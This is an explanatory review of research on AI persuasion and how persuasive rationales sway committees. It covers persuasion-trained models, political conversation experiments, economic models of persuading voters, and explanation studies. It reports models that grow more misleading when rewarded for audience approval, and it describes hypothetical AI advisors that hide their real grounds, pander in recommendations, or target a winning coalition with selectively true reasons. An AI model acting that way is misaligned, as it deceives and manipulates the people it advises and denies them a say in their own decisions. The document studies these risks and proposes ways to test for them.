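### Sales pitches, campaign statements and news posts

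A juror's reported probability directly measures belief, but people who want to persuade usually care about what the audience does. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign statements for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two messages. Twenty simulated readers, all played by GPT-4o mini with different personal backgrounds, each chose the message they preferred. The model then trained on the majority's choice. In the version reported below, it also learned to predict the readers' comments on both messages.

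El and Zou had the trained model compete against the untrained one before the same kind of audience, so a win rate of 50% would mean no gain from training. They used a separate model, GPT-4o, to check each message against the source material for misrepresentation of the product or, in the other two tasks, disinformation.

| Task | Model | Win rate after training | Misleading messages before | Misleading messages after |
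|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Misleading messages increased in five of the six rows, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The largest increase, for Qwen on social media, was 189%. These are relative increases, which can make small changes look large. Qwen's misleading sales pitches rose by 40%, but only from about 9 to about 13 in a test of 1,024 products. El and Zou's abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from two different training methods.

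Many of the distortions were slight. One trained model described a watch case as soft silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. Another wrote that a bombing had killed 80 people when the article gave at least 78. A shopper or reader could easily miss such details, and so could the simulated audience, which had no access to the sources. El and Zou note that real readers could use outside knowledge to penalize invented claims, which might weaken the effect.

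The gain in appeal carried over to people in the one case tested. Participants compared pitches from the trained and untrained Llama models and chose the trained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. They chose the pitch that made them more likely to buy, so the test doesn't measure whether they would have noticed a false claim.

The results also changed with the audience. When El and Zou described the simulated readers by age, income and similar traits instead of personal backgrounds, the trained models still won more contests. Misrepresentation in sales still rose, by an average of 18% across both models and both training methods. But election disinformation did not rise on average, and Llama's social media posts again contained less disinformation after training. Rewarding success with an audience doesn't always produce more falsehood. The outcome seems to depend on what that audience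 likes, which a developer may not know in advance.

### Political conversations with real people

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments. In it, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers measured persuasion by how much further in the model's direction participants' opinions ended up, on average, than those of people who had no such conversation. They also used a language model with web search to check the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made. On a sample of claims, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

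One of their methods resembled the best-of-N selection described earlier. They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change a person's mind. At each turn, the persuader drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. For two open Llama models, this raised the persuasive effect from 7.3 points to about 9.6, and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. For commercial models such as GPT-4.5, it added only 0.6 points to an average effect of 9.8. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the commercial models' drafts were more alike, which gave the reward model less to choose from.

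Fine-tuning the Llama models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations did not make them significantly more persuasive, but the share of their claims that were accurate rose by 4.9 percentage points. Training on persuasive examples therefore does not necessarily make a model less accurate, though this may not hold when the training does make the model more persuasive.

The model's instructions also affected how persuasive it was. The most persuasive of eight prompts told the model to concentrate on facts and evidence, and produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a prompt that just asked it to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than that basic prompt. But emphasizing facts made the model's claims less accurate. With the facts prompt, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation,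 and 62% of them were accurate. With the other prompts, it made fewer than 10, of which 78% were accurate.

That version of GPT-4o was also 3.5 points more persuasive than one from August 2024, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. The two were thought to be the same size and to differ only in the training OpenAI gave them after pretraining. OpenAI has not made public what it changed, so we can't tell from this comparison whether a reward for pleasing users was responsible. But it does suggest that an operator could make an advisor more persuasive and less accurate just by installing an update.

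Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that combining the most persuasive model, prompt and training had an effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. Models in these combinations made 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, of which 30% were inaccurate. The average was 5.6 claims, of which 16% were inaccurate. Inaccurate claims therefore rose from about one per conversation to nearly seven. Models have become more persuasive since then, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compares them with people who persuade for a living.

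The false claims may not have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told a large Llama model to use made-up information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it became no more persuasive. Across all conditions, conversations with more claims were more persuasive, but among conversations with the same number of claims, those with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive. Most likely, people respond to the amount of apparent evidence, and a model that produces a lot of it starts to make mistakes.

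This differs from the Old Bailey game, where inventing evidence was among the strategies most closely linked to a change in belief. Much of the difference may be due to the juror's instructions, which guaranteed that all evidence was true. The inventions also differed in kind, since a signed confession can settle a theft case, but one more wrong statistic about housing seldom settles a political argument. Committee decisions involve both kinds of claim. An invented replication of a pilot study could decide a grant by itself, while an inflated estimate of the number of beneficiaries might only make the proposal seem stronger overall.

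Giving the models information about the listener made little difference. Some received the person's starting opinion and her explanation of it, and some also received her age, party and other details. This added an average of 0.4 points to an effect of 8.5. So in these conversations, models became far more persuasive by presenting many facts than by tailoring their case to the person. An operator who wanted a committee's agreement might likewise find that a long list of merits works better than a carefully chosen borrowed reason, though one vote on one application may depend on a single objection in a way that an average political opinion does not.

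### Why an assigned side leaves the grounds untested

In all the persuasion training described here, someone else chose the position the model argued for. The prosecutor sought a conviction because its instructions required one, and would have done so whatever the evidence. The results therefore concern how the pressure to persuade affects truthfulness. They do not measure how far a model's stated reasons differ from its actual reasons for a recommendation, because the models had made no recommendations of their own. Audiences also expect something different from a prosecutor than from an advisor, since nobody takes a prosecutor's speech as an account of how he came to believe the defendant was guilty.

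A borrowed reason would even count as good conduct in the Old Bailey game. The 31 permitted strategies include appealing to shared values and presenting information that confirms what the listener already believes. The prosecutor may also leave out any evidence that helps the defendant. The grants advisor breaks none of these rules. Its praise of the method is true, and keeping quiet about past grants is not a forbidden strategy. Preference training can encourage that silence by itself.

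This makes penalties for false claims an incomplete remedy for advisors. They would discourage invention, but the advisor would still be rewarded when the audience agrees, and one of the easiest remaining ways to win agreement is to give a true reason that the audience already accepts. An advisor trained this way might pass every fact-check and still borrow more of its reasons from the audience than before.

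To test this, researchers could let a model make its own recommendations and use counterfactual tests to find the grounds for them. They could then hold the recommendations fixed and train only the rationales, rewarding them for changing readers' beliefs and penalizing false claims. If the trained rationales left out the strongest grounds more often, mostly when readers disliked those grounds, persuasion training would have made the stated reasons diverge from the actual ones without any false statements about the case.

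## How persuading a voting group differs from persuading one person

The model prosecutor in the Old Bailey game had to convince one juror. A grants advisor that wants a project funded needs only three of five votes. The members want different things from a project, and each can see or guess what the others think of it. Economists studied these differences long before language models gave advice, mostly by working out how a self-interested person would get a proposal through a committee.

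### When one member's support wins another's

*Consensus building* (Caillaud and Tirole, 2007) models a sponsor who wants a committee to approve a project. Each member will either gain an amount G from the project or lose an amount L, and nobody knows in advance which. If the committee rejects the project, everyone gets zero. The sponsor can choose which members receive a detailed report but cannot falsify it. A member who spends time and effort worth c studying the report learns for certain whether she would gain.

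Consider a member who decides alone and believes she would gain with probability p. If she approves without studying the report, she expects pG − (1 − p)L. If she studies it and approves only when she finds that she would gain, she expects pG − c. Comparing these options with each other and with rejection gives three thresholds:

- Studying beats rejecting if pG − c ≥ 0, which means p ≥ c/G.
- Approving unread beats rejecting if pG − (1 − p)L ≥ 0, which means p ≥ L/(G + L).
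- Approving unread beats studying if (1 − p)L ≤ c, which means p ≥ 1 − c/L.

With G = L = 1 and c = 0.2, the thresholds are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. A member below 0.2 rejects the project whatever the sponsor offers her. Between 0.2 and 0.8, she studies a report if she gets one, and above 0.8 she approves without reading it. If there is no report, she approves above 0.5 and rejects below it.

Now suppose two members, Ruth and Omar, must both approve. Ruth would gain with probability 0.6 and Omar with probability 0.4, and the chance that both would gain is 0.35. If their interests were unrelated, that chance would be only 0.24, so good news for one is also good news for the other. Without a report, Omar votes no and the project fails. The sponsor's chance of winning approval with a report depends on which members read it.

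| Who studies the report | Chance that both approve | What Omar expects to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth, then Omar if she approves | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| Omar only | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Ruth only | 0.60 | 0.10 |

The sponsor does best by giving the report to Ruth alone. If she studies it and approves, Omar can infer that she would gain, which raises the probability that he would gain to 0.35/0.6, or about 0.58. Because this is above 0.5, he approves without reading anything. Caillaud and Tirole call this a persuasion cascade.

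Nobody has told Omar anything false, and given what he knows, he is right to follow Ruth. But he loses from 42% of the projects they approve this way. He would have done better to read the report himself, and he would have wanted to, since 0.58 is still below 0.8, but the sponsor never offers it to him.

Ruth's support persuades Omar only because she might have refused, so a more supportive ally can hurt the sponsor. If she had started at 0.9, she would have approved without reading, and Omar would have learned nothing from her vote. The sponsor would then have had to let Omar study the report, and the chance of approval would have fallen to 0.4.

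In a larger committee, a sponsor often does better by briefing someone other than the member whose vote decides the outcome. Suppose the five members of a grants committee would gain from a project with probabilities 0.9, 0.7, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, and a project that benefits one member also benefits everyone with a higher probability. A majority needs the member at 0.4, but the sponsor should brief the member at 0.7. Her approval raises the probability for the member at 0.4 to 0.57, and the project passes 70% of the time, compared with 40% if the sponsor briefs the member at 0.4 directly. This result for majority voting assumes that members can see who has studied the report and discuss it openly. *Informational Lobbying and Legislative Voting* (Schnakenberg 2017) reaches a similar conclusion about legislatures. If access to legislators is costly, interest groups prefer to brief allies, who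 then persuade their less sympathetic colleagues.

An AI advisor could start a cascade by giving its fullest case to one respected member. In the model, what she reads is accurate by assumption. If the advisor instead gave her a reason it did not rely on, her colleagues would pick up her mistaken belief about why it made its recommendation, and they would have no text of their own to check.

The sponsor can do better still by keeping members unsure whether anyone has read the report. Suppose each of two members believes she has a 40% chance of gaining from the project, and the chance that both gain is 28%. If the sponsor openly briefs one of them, the project passes 40% of the time. If he secretly briefs one of them 71% of the time and nobody otherwise, a member who hasn't seen the report is still barely willing to approve, because her colleague has probably read it. The project then passes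 57% of the time, and in half of those cases neither member has read the report. Caillaud and Tirole point out that the scheme fails if the members talk before they vote.

### When others' support is bad news

A cascade depends on members having similar interests. Where their interests conflict, a colleague's support can be a reason to vote no. *The Political Economy of Zero-Sum Thinking* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2024) gives an example in which Ann, Bella and Carol vote by simple majority on a policy that would give two of them a gain of 2 and the third a loss of 3. Each is equally likely to be the loser, so each expects to gain (2 + 2 − 3)/3, or 1/3. If they knew nothing more, all three would vote yes.

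Now suppose each voter has a small chance of privately learning whether she would win or lose. Ann has learned nothing and expects other uninformed voters to vote no. Her vote matters only if Bella and Carol split, and then the yes vote must come from someone who knows she is a winner. The one remaining winner is about equally likely to be Ann or the other no voter. Ann's chance of winning has therefore fallen from two-thirds to about a half, and she now expects to lose 0.5 if the policy passes. She votes no, the others reason in the same way, and the group almost certainly rejects a policy that all three probably favoured.

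This outcome is not inevitable, because the policy passes if the uninformed voters expect one another to vote yes. Ali and colleagues also find that the distrust can arise if voters learn who is first in line for the benefit, but cannot if they learn only about the total benefit. An advisor that tells a committee member what her own department stands to gain is giving her the kind of information that can lead to distrust.

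### True advice that leaves every voter worse off

Groups can also approve proposals that they should reject. *Expert advice to a voting body* (Schnakenberg, 2015) shows that an expert can use information to lower every voter's expected welfare. The previous example illustrates this result if the two winners gain only 1 each while the loser still loses 3.

| Who would lose | Ann | Bella | Carol | Vote once they know |
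|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | −3 | +1 | +1 | Passes 2–1 |
| Bella | +1 | −3 | +1 | Passes 2–1 |
| Carol | +1 | +1 | −3 | Passes 2–1 |

Each voter now expects to lose 1/3 if the proposal passes, so without advice all three vote no. An expert who knows which voter would lose, and wants the proposal to pass, only has to tell the truth. If she names Ann, then Bella and Carol vote yes. The proposal passes whichever name she gives, so she has no reason to lie and the voters have good reason to believe her. But before she speaks, each voter can expect her advice to leave them 1/3 worse off, because without it the proposal would fail and they would lose nothing.

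Accurate reasons therefore do not by themselves protect a group. Fact-checking the expert would find no errors. Fully disclosing her motives would not help either, because Bella and Carol gain from voting yes whatever she wants. One could fairly blame the voting rule instead of the expert, since a majority vote counts how many people gain and ignores how much the others lose, but the rule did no harm until someone told the voters whether they would gain or lose.

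Partial information can do similar damage in cases where full information would not. *Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) describes a proposal that gives one of three voters, Ann, Bella or Carol, a payoff of 1.1 and the other two a payoff of -1 each. With full information, the two losers vote it down. With no information, each voter expects to lose 0.3, so they all vote it down. A politician who wants it to pass can commission an inquiry that reveals only the name of one voter who would lose. If Carol is named, then Ann and Bella each have an even chance of winning, so each expects to gain 0.05 and votes yes. The same happens if the inquiry names Ann or Bella, so the proposal always passes. This leaves every voter worse off on average, even though the inquiry was truthful and they all understood how it worked. An advisor that chooses which true considerations to mention has a similar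 power.

Requiring unanimity would block the proposal in both examples, because the losses exceed the gains and at least one voter always expects to lose. Alonso and Câmara also find that the more votes a politician needs, the more informative an inquiry he may have to provide. If the voters agree on which circumstances make the proposal better or worse, and most would reject it without an inquiry, then a majority prefer any supermajority rule to a simple majority. If they would also all agree on the decision once they knew the facts, every voter prefers unanimity. But a high threshold can block good proposals, and unanimity guarantees only that no member expects to lose. Omar, for example, had a veto but still approved projects he would have rejected if he had read the report.

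Schnakenberg (2017), in *The downsides of information transmission and voting*, compares three other remedies. Adding competing experts does not eliminate the problem, and neither does having the group consider a proposal one dimension at a time. Restricting the expert to a yes-or-no endorsement doesn't eliminate it either, but it avoids the worst manipulation and preserves some useful advice. In the example with Ann, Bella and Carol, an expert who could only endorse or oppose would endorse every time, so the voters would learn nothing and reject the proposal. The drawback of restricting an AI advisor this way is that a committee that receives only "fund" or "reject" has no reasons to examine or record.

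### One rationale for everyone, or one for each member

The expert in Schnakenberg's setting speaks to all the voters at once. An AI model can easily speak to each one separately, and Kerman, Herings and Karos (2020), in *Persuading Strategic Voters*, work out what a sender could gain from doing so. In their example, a government wants a three-member committee to approve a ban on cars on certain days, which needs two votes to pass. All three members want to approve the ban only if it would benefit society. They initially believe there is a 30% chance that it would, and each votes yes if their estimate reaches 50%.

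| What the government gives the committee | Chance of approval |
|---|---|
| Fully informative research | 30% |
| One biased study that everyone reads | 60% |
| A separate biased study for each member | 58% |
| An honest study for one random member, a biased one for the other two | 75% |

In the second and third rows, a biased study always favours a beneficial ban and also favours a harmful one three times in seven. A favourable result therefore means the ban is equally likely to be beneficial or harmful, which is just enough for a yes vote.

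The last arrangement works because the government needs only two votes, so it doesn't have to mislead the third member. When the ban is harmful, one member sees the honest study and is warned, while the other two see the biased study, which misleads them with probability 9/14. Each member is still misled in only three out of seven cases where the ban is harmful, so a favourable message is as credible to her as before. *Persuading part of an audience* (Salcedo, 2019) likewise finds that a sender can gain credibility by telling some listeners the truth while lying to others. *Pivotal persuasion* (Chan, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) finds that private messages also help a sender when voters personally lose something by voting yes and some lose more than others. An earlier version, *Discriminatory Persuasion* (Chan, Li and Wang, 2015), explains that each voter belongs to several possible winning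 coalitions and cannot tell from her own message which one she is in.

The car-ban scheme has two weaknesses. If the members compare their messages, they will learn that one of them received a warning, which happens only when the ban is harmful. Even without comparing messages, a careful member can work out that she should vote no, because her vote is decisive only if her two colleagues disagree, and they disagree only if one of them received a warning. Kerman and colleagues show that when members reason this way and the rule is not unanimity, the sender's best plan ensures that no single vote is ever decisive. Few committee members probably reason this way, but most could compare their messages.

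When committee members each consult the same AI model in separate conversations, they also receive private messages. If nothing coordinates those conversations, the closest comparison is the row with separate biased studies, where the government does slightly worse than with one public study. The larger risk is that an operator chooses each member's rationale while taking into account the rationales given to the others. Requiring that all members receive the same rationale would prevent this, but that shared rationale could still be biased.

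### Agreeing on a verdict but not on the reasons

When committee members vote the same way for different reasons, their majority votes on connected questions can contradict one another. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. It can arise in the grants committee if each member votes to fund the project when she finds at least one of two reasons sufficient.

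| Member | Are the past grants reason enough? | Is the new method reason enough? | Fund the project? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | Yes |
| C | No | Yes | Yes |
| D | No | No | No |
| E | No | No | No |
| Majority | No (2–3) | No (1–4) | Yes (3–2) |

The committee funds the project although a majority rejects each reason for funding it. If it had voted on the reasons first and let those votes decide, it would have rejected the project. The opposite can happen when a project has to meet several conditions. Suppose it must be original, feasible and affordable, and a different one of the five members doubts each condition. Every condition passes 4–1, but three members think the project fails a condition, so it loses a direct vote 2–3.

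Whoever chooses the questions can therefore choose the result. Changing the voting threshold doesn't remove the problem in general. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure can guarantee consistent answers to connected questions if it treats all members alike and settles every question by the same rule, using only the votes on that question.

None of this requires dishonesty. An advisor that openly gave the whole committee both reasons would win the same three votes. But the members would then see that A and B had relied on a criterion that C rejects, and could discuss whether to make the award on that basis. If A and B had read only about the past grants and C only about the method, they would probably not notice the disagreement until the secretary tried to write the minutes, if they noticed it at all. Any single reason the secretary wrote down would be one that most of the committee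 had rejected.

### When the recommendation itself shifts

In all these examples the sender has a fixed proposal and chooses what to reveal about it. An advisor that has to choose between projects can also recommend whichever one the committee is more likely to accept. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) shows that this can happen even when the advisor and the decision-maker agree on which project is better. The interests of the two differ only over choosing neither project, which has some value for the decision-maker and none for the advisor.

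In their example, recast here as a funding decision, a risky project is worth either 1 or 7 to the funder and a safe one either 4 or 6, with both values equally likely in each case. Only the advisor knows the true values, and keeping the money is worth 5.2 to the funder. If the advisor always names the better project, a recommendation of the risky one means that it is worth 7, so the funder accepts. A recommendation of the safe one means that the risky one is worth 1, but the safe one could still be worth 4 or 6. That averages 5, so the funder keeps her money, even though before the advice she would have rated the safe project higher than the risky one, at 5 against 4.

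The advisor now has a reason to misreport. When the risky project is worth 1 and the safe one 4, it recommends the risky one a third of the time. This is pandering, which means shifting a recommendation towards the option that would look better if the advisor were honest. Because the advisor recommends the safe project less often when it is worth only 4, the safe project is now worth 5.2 on average when recommended. The funder accepts a recommendation of the safe project a quarter of the time, which is just enough to keep the advisor from pandering more.

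This pandering hurts both the funder and the advisor. The funder expects 5.75, but she would get 6 if she could promise to accept any recommendation and the advisor responded honestly. The advisor panders more as keeping the money becomes more attractive, and once keeping it is worth more than 5.5, the funder ignores the advisor. A decision-maker who is harder to satisfy may therefore get worse advice.

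An AI advisor that pandered would have a reason for its recommendation that its rationale would probably not mention. If it recommends the risky project and praises its potential, the funder will not learn that it chose that project partly because she would probably have refused the other. Researchers could test for pandering by keeping the applications the same and changing only the description of who will decide. If the recommendation changed, it would depend on the audience as well as the projects, much as models in some debate experiments have chosen the position that suited the judge. Che and colleagues' model has a single decision-maker, but in a committee the same pressure would presumably favour whichever project could win a majority.

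### What would make these models apply to an AI advisor

Nearly all these results assume a strategic sender who wants a particular outcome, knows what the voters care about and plans messages accordingly. An operator with a stake in the decision fits this description, and the AI model is just a capable tool. But selection can produce the same pattern even when neither the operator nor the model planned it.

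Suppose an operator has two drafts of a rationale for the five-member committee and can predict how likely each member is to agree with each draft. One draft appeals moderately to everyone, while the other appeals strongly to three members and puts off the other two. If the members vote independently, the drafts score as follows.

| Draft | Chance that each member agrees | Average agreement | Chance of a majority | Chance of unanimity |
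|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 60% for all five | 60% | 68% | 8% |
| Targeted | 95% for three, 5% for two | 59% | 87% | 0.2% |

An operator who scores drafts by average agreement will keep the broad draft. Scoring by the chance of winning the vote also favours the broad draft under unanimity, but favours the targeted draft under majority rule. A model trained to maximise the chance of winning the vote could learn, without being told to, to write for a winning coalition and neglect everyone else, if it had some information about the members.

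El and Zou's experiment is probably the closest so far, since they trained their models on a majority's choice. Their results do not show whether the models learned to stop trying to persuade a minority of readers.

The economists' models may also overestimate how well a committee can resist persuasion, because the voters in these models usually understand how the sender chooses messages. The members in the car-ban example know that a favourable study is often wrong. If they simply believed it, the government could get the ban approved every time by commissioning a study that always favoured the ban. A real committee seldom knows how an operator selected the rationale it is reading. But real members usually talk before they vote, and several of the schemes described above work only if they don't.

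A group can also do worse with an advisor that has no agenda. Buechel, Mechtenberg and Wagner, in *When do Proxy Advisors Improve Corporate Decisions?*, study votes in which everyone has the same interests. Their main example is the firms that advise shareholders how to vote. They find that a single expert's advice can make the vote less likely to produce the right decision, while adding a second, independent expert makes it more likely. To see how one expert could do harm, suppose five committee members each judge correctly 65% of the time, independently of one another. Their majority is right 76% of the time. If they all follow an advisor that is right 70% of the time, each member votes correctly more often, but the committee is right only 70% of the time.

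Researchers could test whether an advisor behaves like a strategic sender by giving it the same applications and the same members many times and changing only the voting rule. A project's merits don't depend on whether it needs three votes or five. If the advisor recommended different projects under the two rules, or gave different reasons for the same project, the number of votes needed would be influencing its advice.

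## How persuasive rationales affect readers and discussing groups

Researchers who build formal models of voting have to assume how committee members will react to what they read, but they can measure those reactions in experiments. In most of these experiments, one participant at a time sees a recommendation from an AI model, with or without reasons, and chooses whether to follow it. Compliance is how often participants follow the advice. Discrimination, the ability to tell good advice from bad, is measured by how much more often they follow correct recommendations than incorrect ones.

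A rationale can raise compliance and lower discrimination at the same time. In this invented example, an advisor's pass-or-fail recommendations are right 70% of the time, and a persuasive rationale changes one reader's behaviour.

| | Recommendation alone | With a persuasive rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the advice when it is right | 80% | 85% |
| Follows the advice when it is wrong | 60% | 75% |
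| Follows the advice overall | 74% | 82% |
| Decides correctly | 68% | 67% |

The reader decides correctly when she follows right advice or rejects wrong advice, so without the rationale her accuracy is 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.40, or 68%. The rationale raises her compliance by 8 points and halves the gap between how often she follows right and wrong advice, from 20 points to 10, but her accuracy barely changes. When the advisor is right 70% of the time, a rationale lowers accuracy only if it raises compliance with wrong advice more than 7/3 times as much as compliance with right advice. Accuracy in an experiment can therefore stay the same even though readers have become much worse at catching the advisor's mistakes.

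### Screening proposals at MIT Solve

The experiment closest to the grants example took place at MIT Solve, the programme for social ventures. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues had 72 experts and 156 community screeners do the first round of screening on 48 real proposals to a global health challenge. The experts were already connected with the programme, such as staff, sponsors and reviewers. Each screener used a list of criteria, some objective and some subjective, to decide whether a proposal should advance.

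Screeners had no AI help in one condition, saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail the proposal in a second, and saw the recommendation with a rationale in a third. The researchers described the rationales as plausible narratives that fit the output, and did not treat them as reports of how GPT-4 had reached its verdict. They wanted to know how such text would influence people.

Screeners with AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a proposal than those without it. When GPT-4's objection concerned an objective criterion, seeing a rationale made no significant difference to how often screeners followed it. When the objection concerned a subjective criterion, screeners followed it 12 points more often if they saw a rationale. The pattern was the same for experts and community screeners. Screeners can check an objective criterion against the application but have little to check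 an opinion against, and the reasons that persuade a grants committee are mostly subjective.

In the mouse-tracking data, however, screeners who clicked more while considering an objection on an objective criterion were more likely to overrule it, especially if they had seen a rationale. A rationale may therefore give an attentive reader something specific to check. But screeners who already doubted the advice may have clicked more, so the clicking may not have caused the overruling.

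These 2024 findings are about what screeners did with the advice, and they can be read in two ways. The paper warned that persuasive narratives could lead people to accept advice uncritically. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary for executives, *The Future of Decision-Making*, repeated the warning but was more favourable overall. It presented the extra rejections as a sign of rigour and the version with rationales as particularly effective, by which it meant that screeners followed the advice more often.

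The rationales looked worse in later versions of the study, which compared the decisions with a standard of quality. In the 3,002 screening decisions described in the abstract of *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), screeners did better with AI help than without it, whether or not they saw a rationale. Adding rationales to the recommendations increased compliance but did not improve the decisions. Screeners were more likely to agree with the AI when its narrative was persuasive and when its judgements on different criteria fitted together, which suggests that they used coherence as a shortcut.

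The 2026 version reaches a harsher conclusion, which Wright (2026) quotes in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*. It found that recommendations alone improved decisions and that narrative explanations did not, despite higher compliance. The rationales made screeners especially likely to follow advice to reject, even when it was wrong, so they turned down more proposals that an independent expert panel thought should have advanced. Screeners also made fewer "productive overrides", the researchers' term for correctly refusing bad advice.

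The 2025 and 2026 versions differ on whether advice with a rationale was better than no AI, but in both, adding the rationale raised compliance without improving decisions. The standard of quality was a panel's opinion, and such opinions can be noisy, as the weak agreement among British grant reviewers shows. A noisy standard would make a real improvement harder to detect, but it would not by itself produce extra wrong rejections in one condition. Those rejections are also the more serious mistake at this stage, because later reviewers will look again at a weak proposal that passes, but probably not at a good one that fails.

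### Changing only how persuasive the reasons are

Lane and colleagues compared giving a rationale with giving none. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, also varied how persuasive the rationale was meant to be. They gave 320 people short profiles and asked them to judge either whether a student would pass a class or whether an adult earned above a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, and three quarters also saw an explanation that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive. Each person made 20 judgements and learned after each one whether it was right.

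The researchers used only cases in which GPT-4o made the same prediction for every style of explanation they requested. The recommendation therefore stayed the same while the reasons varied, as when an operator chooses among drafts with the same "fund" recommendation.

The researchers had predicted that more persuasive explanations would raise reliance on the AI and lower accuracy. Accuracy did not change reliably (p = 0.44). People followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with the AI's prediction alone (p = 0.03). The somewhat persuasive explanations had a similar but less certain effect. The increase tapered off with the extremely persuasive ones, whose exaggerated and manipulative language may have put readers off.

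An operator who optimizes for acceptance would be unlikely to end up with such language, because drafts that readers distrust would score badly. The surviving drafts might sound quite neutral. In the British political conversations, too, models were most persuasive when told to concentrate on facts and evidence. A committee therefore can't infer from a measured tone that nobody selected the text to persuade it.

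Marusich and colleagues analyzed right and wrong predictions separately and found that much of the extra reliance was on the wrong ones. People who saw only the prediction were fairly good at sensing when to ignore it, and people who also read an explanation were worse at it. About 30% of participants were more accurate than the AI when they saw the prediction alone or with a neutral explanation, compared with about 23% when the explanation was persuasive, though this difference was not significant. These comparisons were exploratory, so they are weaker evidence than the planned tests.

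The experiment can't rule out small effects on accuracy in either direction. Eighty readers saw each style of explanation and made 20 judgements each, so chance alone could shift the difference in accuracy between two styles by about 3 percentage points. If explanations had made people 5 points more likely to follow both right and wrong advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time, accuracy would have risen by only 2 points, and the experiment could easily have missed it.

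Other studies also find that explanations often fail to improve decisions. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people with AI advice did not make significantly better decisions when a language model analysed each feature of the case for them. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) suggests a possible reason. Participants welcomed explanations of the AI's advice but did not accept significantly more or less of it. Eye tracking showed that they looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan they were supposed to be judging. The explanation seems to have replaced some of their own checking, which is also how the 2026 version of the MIT Solve study accounts for the missing overrides.

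In all these experiments the AI argued for the answer it had given. Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive explanations by large language models …*, tested how explanations meant to mislead affect what people believe about misinformation. According to Marusich and colleagues' summary, such explanations can be more persuasive than accurate explanations or no explanation. One likely reason is that an honest explanation is limited to the available facts, while a deceptive one can include whatever the reader would find convincing, which is closer to fabrication than to borrowing a reason.

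Experiments on opinions suggest that the effects of AI persuasion can be large or small. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and raised nearly three times as much in real donations as professional canvassers did. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), a chatbot covertly argued against people's views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single openly persuasive conversation. Advice to a committee is more like the open conversation because, although the selection of the reasons is hidden, it argues directly for a decision that members are about to make.

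### Reasons that make people refuse advice

The argument that rewarding an AI advisor for acceptance leads it to hide its reasons assumes that people agree less often when a rationale mentions something they dislike. Two experiments support this assumption. Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes one by De-Arteaga and colleagues, in which an AI predicted from short biographies whether someone was a teacher or a professor. Its explanations highlighted either relevant words, such as "research", or gendered words, such as "she". People were 4.5 percentage points more likely to overrule the AI when they saw the gendered words, because they suspected bias. These overrides were no more accurate than the others.

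In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) found a similar reaction among people who played lenders and received an AI's predictions of which borrowers would default. They were more likely to reject the AI's most profitable recommendation if an explanation revealed that it penalised non-White or female borrowers. An operator who wanted either group to follow the AI would do better with explanations that left out the feature people objected to.

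Chan also found that when participants' own bonuses depended on repayment, some asked for the AI's predictions but avoided the explanations. Participants avoided the explanations less when these were framed as purely financial or the demographic details were hidden. A committee with a strong interest in a quick decision may likewise be content with a rationale that spares it an awkward discussion, and would then have little reason to ask what it left out.

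When people don't learn the grounds for a recommendation, they can lose more than accuracy. A lender who refuses to charge someone more for being a woman may know that the prediction is sound and still object to using it. Similarly, if the three members of the grants committee who dislike past grants as a criterion knew the advisor had relied on it, they might overrule the advisor without making the awards any more successful. Hiding the criterion would still deprive them of a say in how the committee spends its money.

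In a second experiment by Chan, however, explanations improved decisions when they complemented information that only the participant had, although participants undervalued these explanations. Committee members usually each know something the advisor doesn't, so a rationale could help them if they managed to combine it with what they know.

### From one reader to five votes

The people in these experiments decided alone. Applying the invented figures in the table above to a committee of five that decides by majority gives a rough idea of how voting would change the rationale's effect. If the members judge independently, the effect is larger than it was for one reader.

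| | Recommendation alone | With a persuasive rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Majority follows the advice when it is right | 94% | 97% |
| Majority follows the advice when it is wrong | 68% | 90% |
| Committee decides correctly | 75% | 71% |

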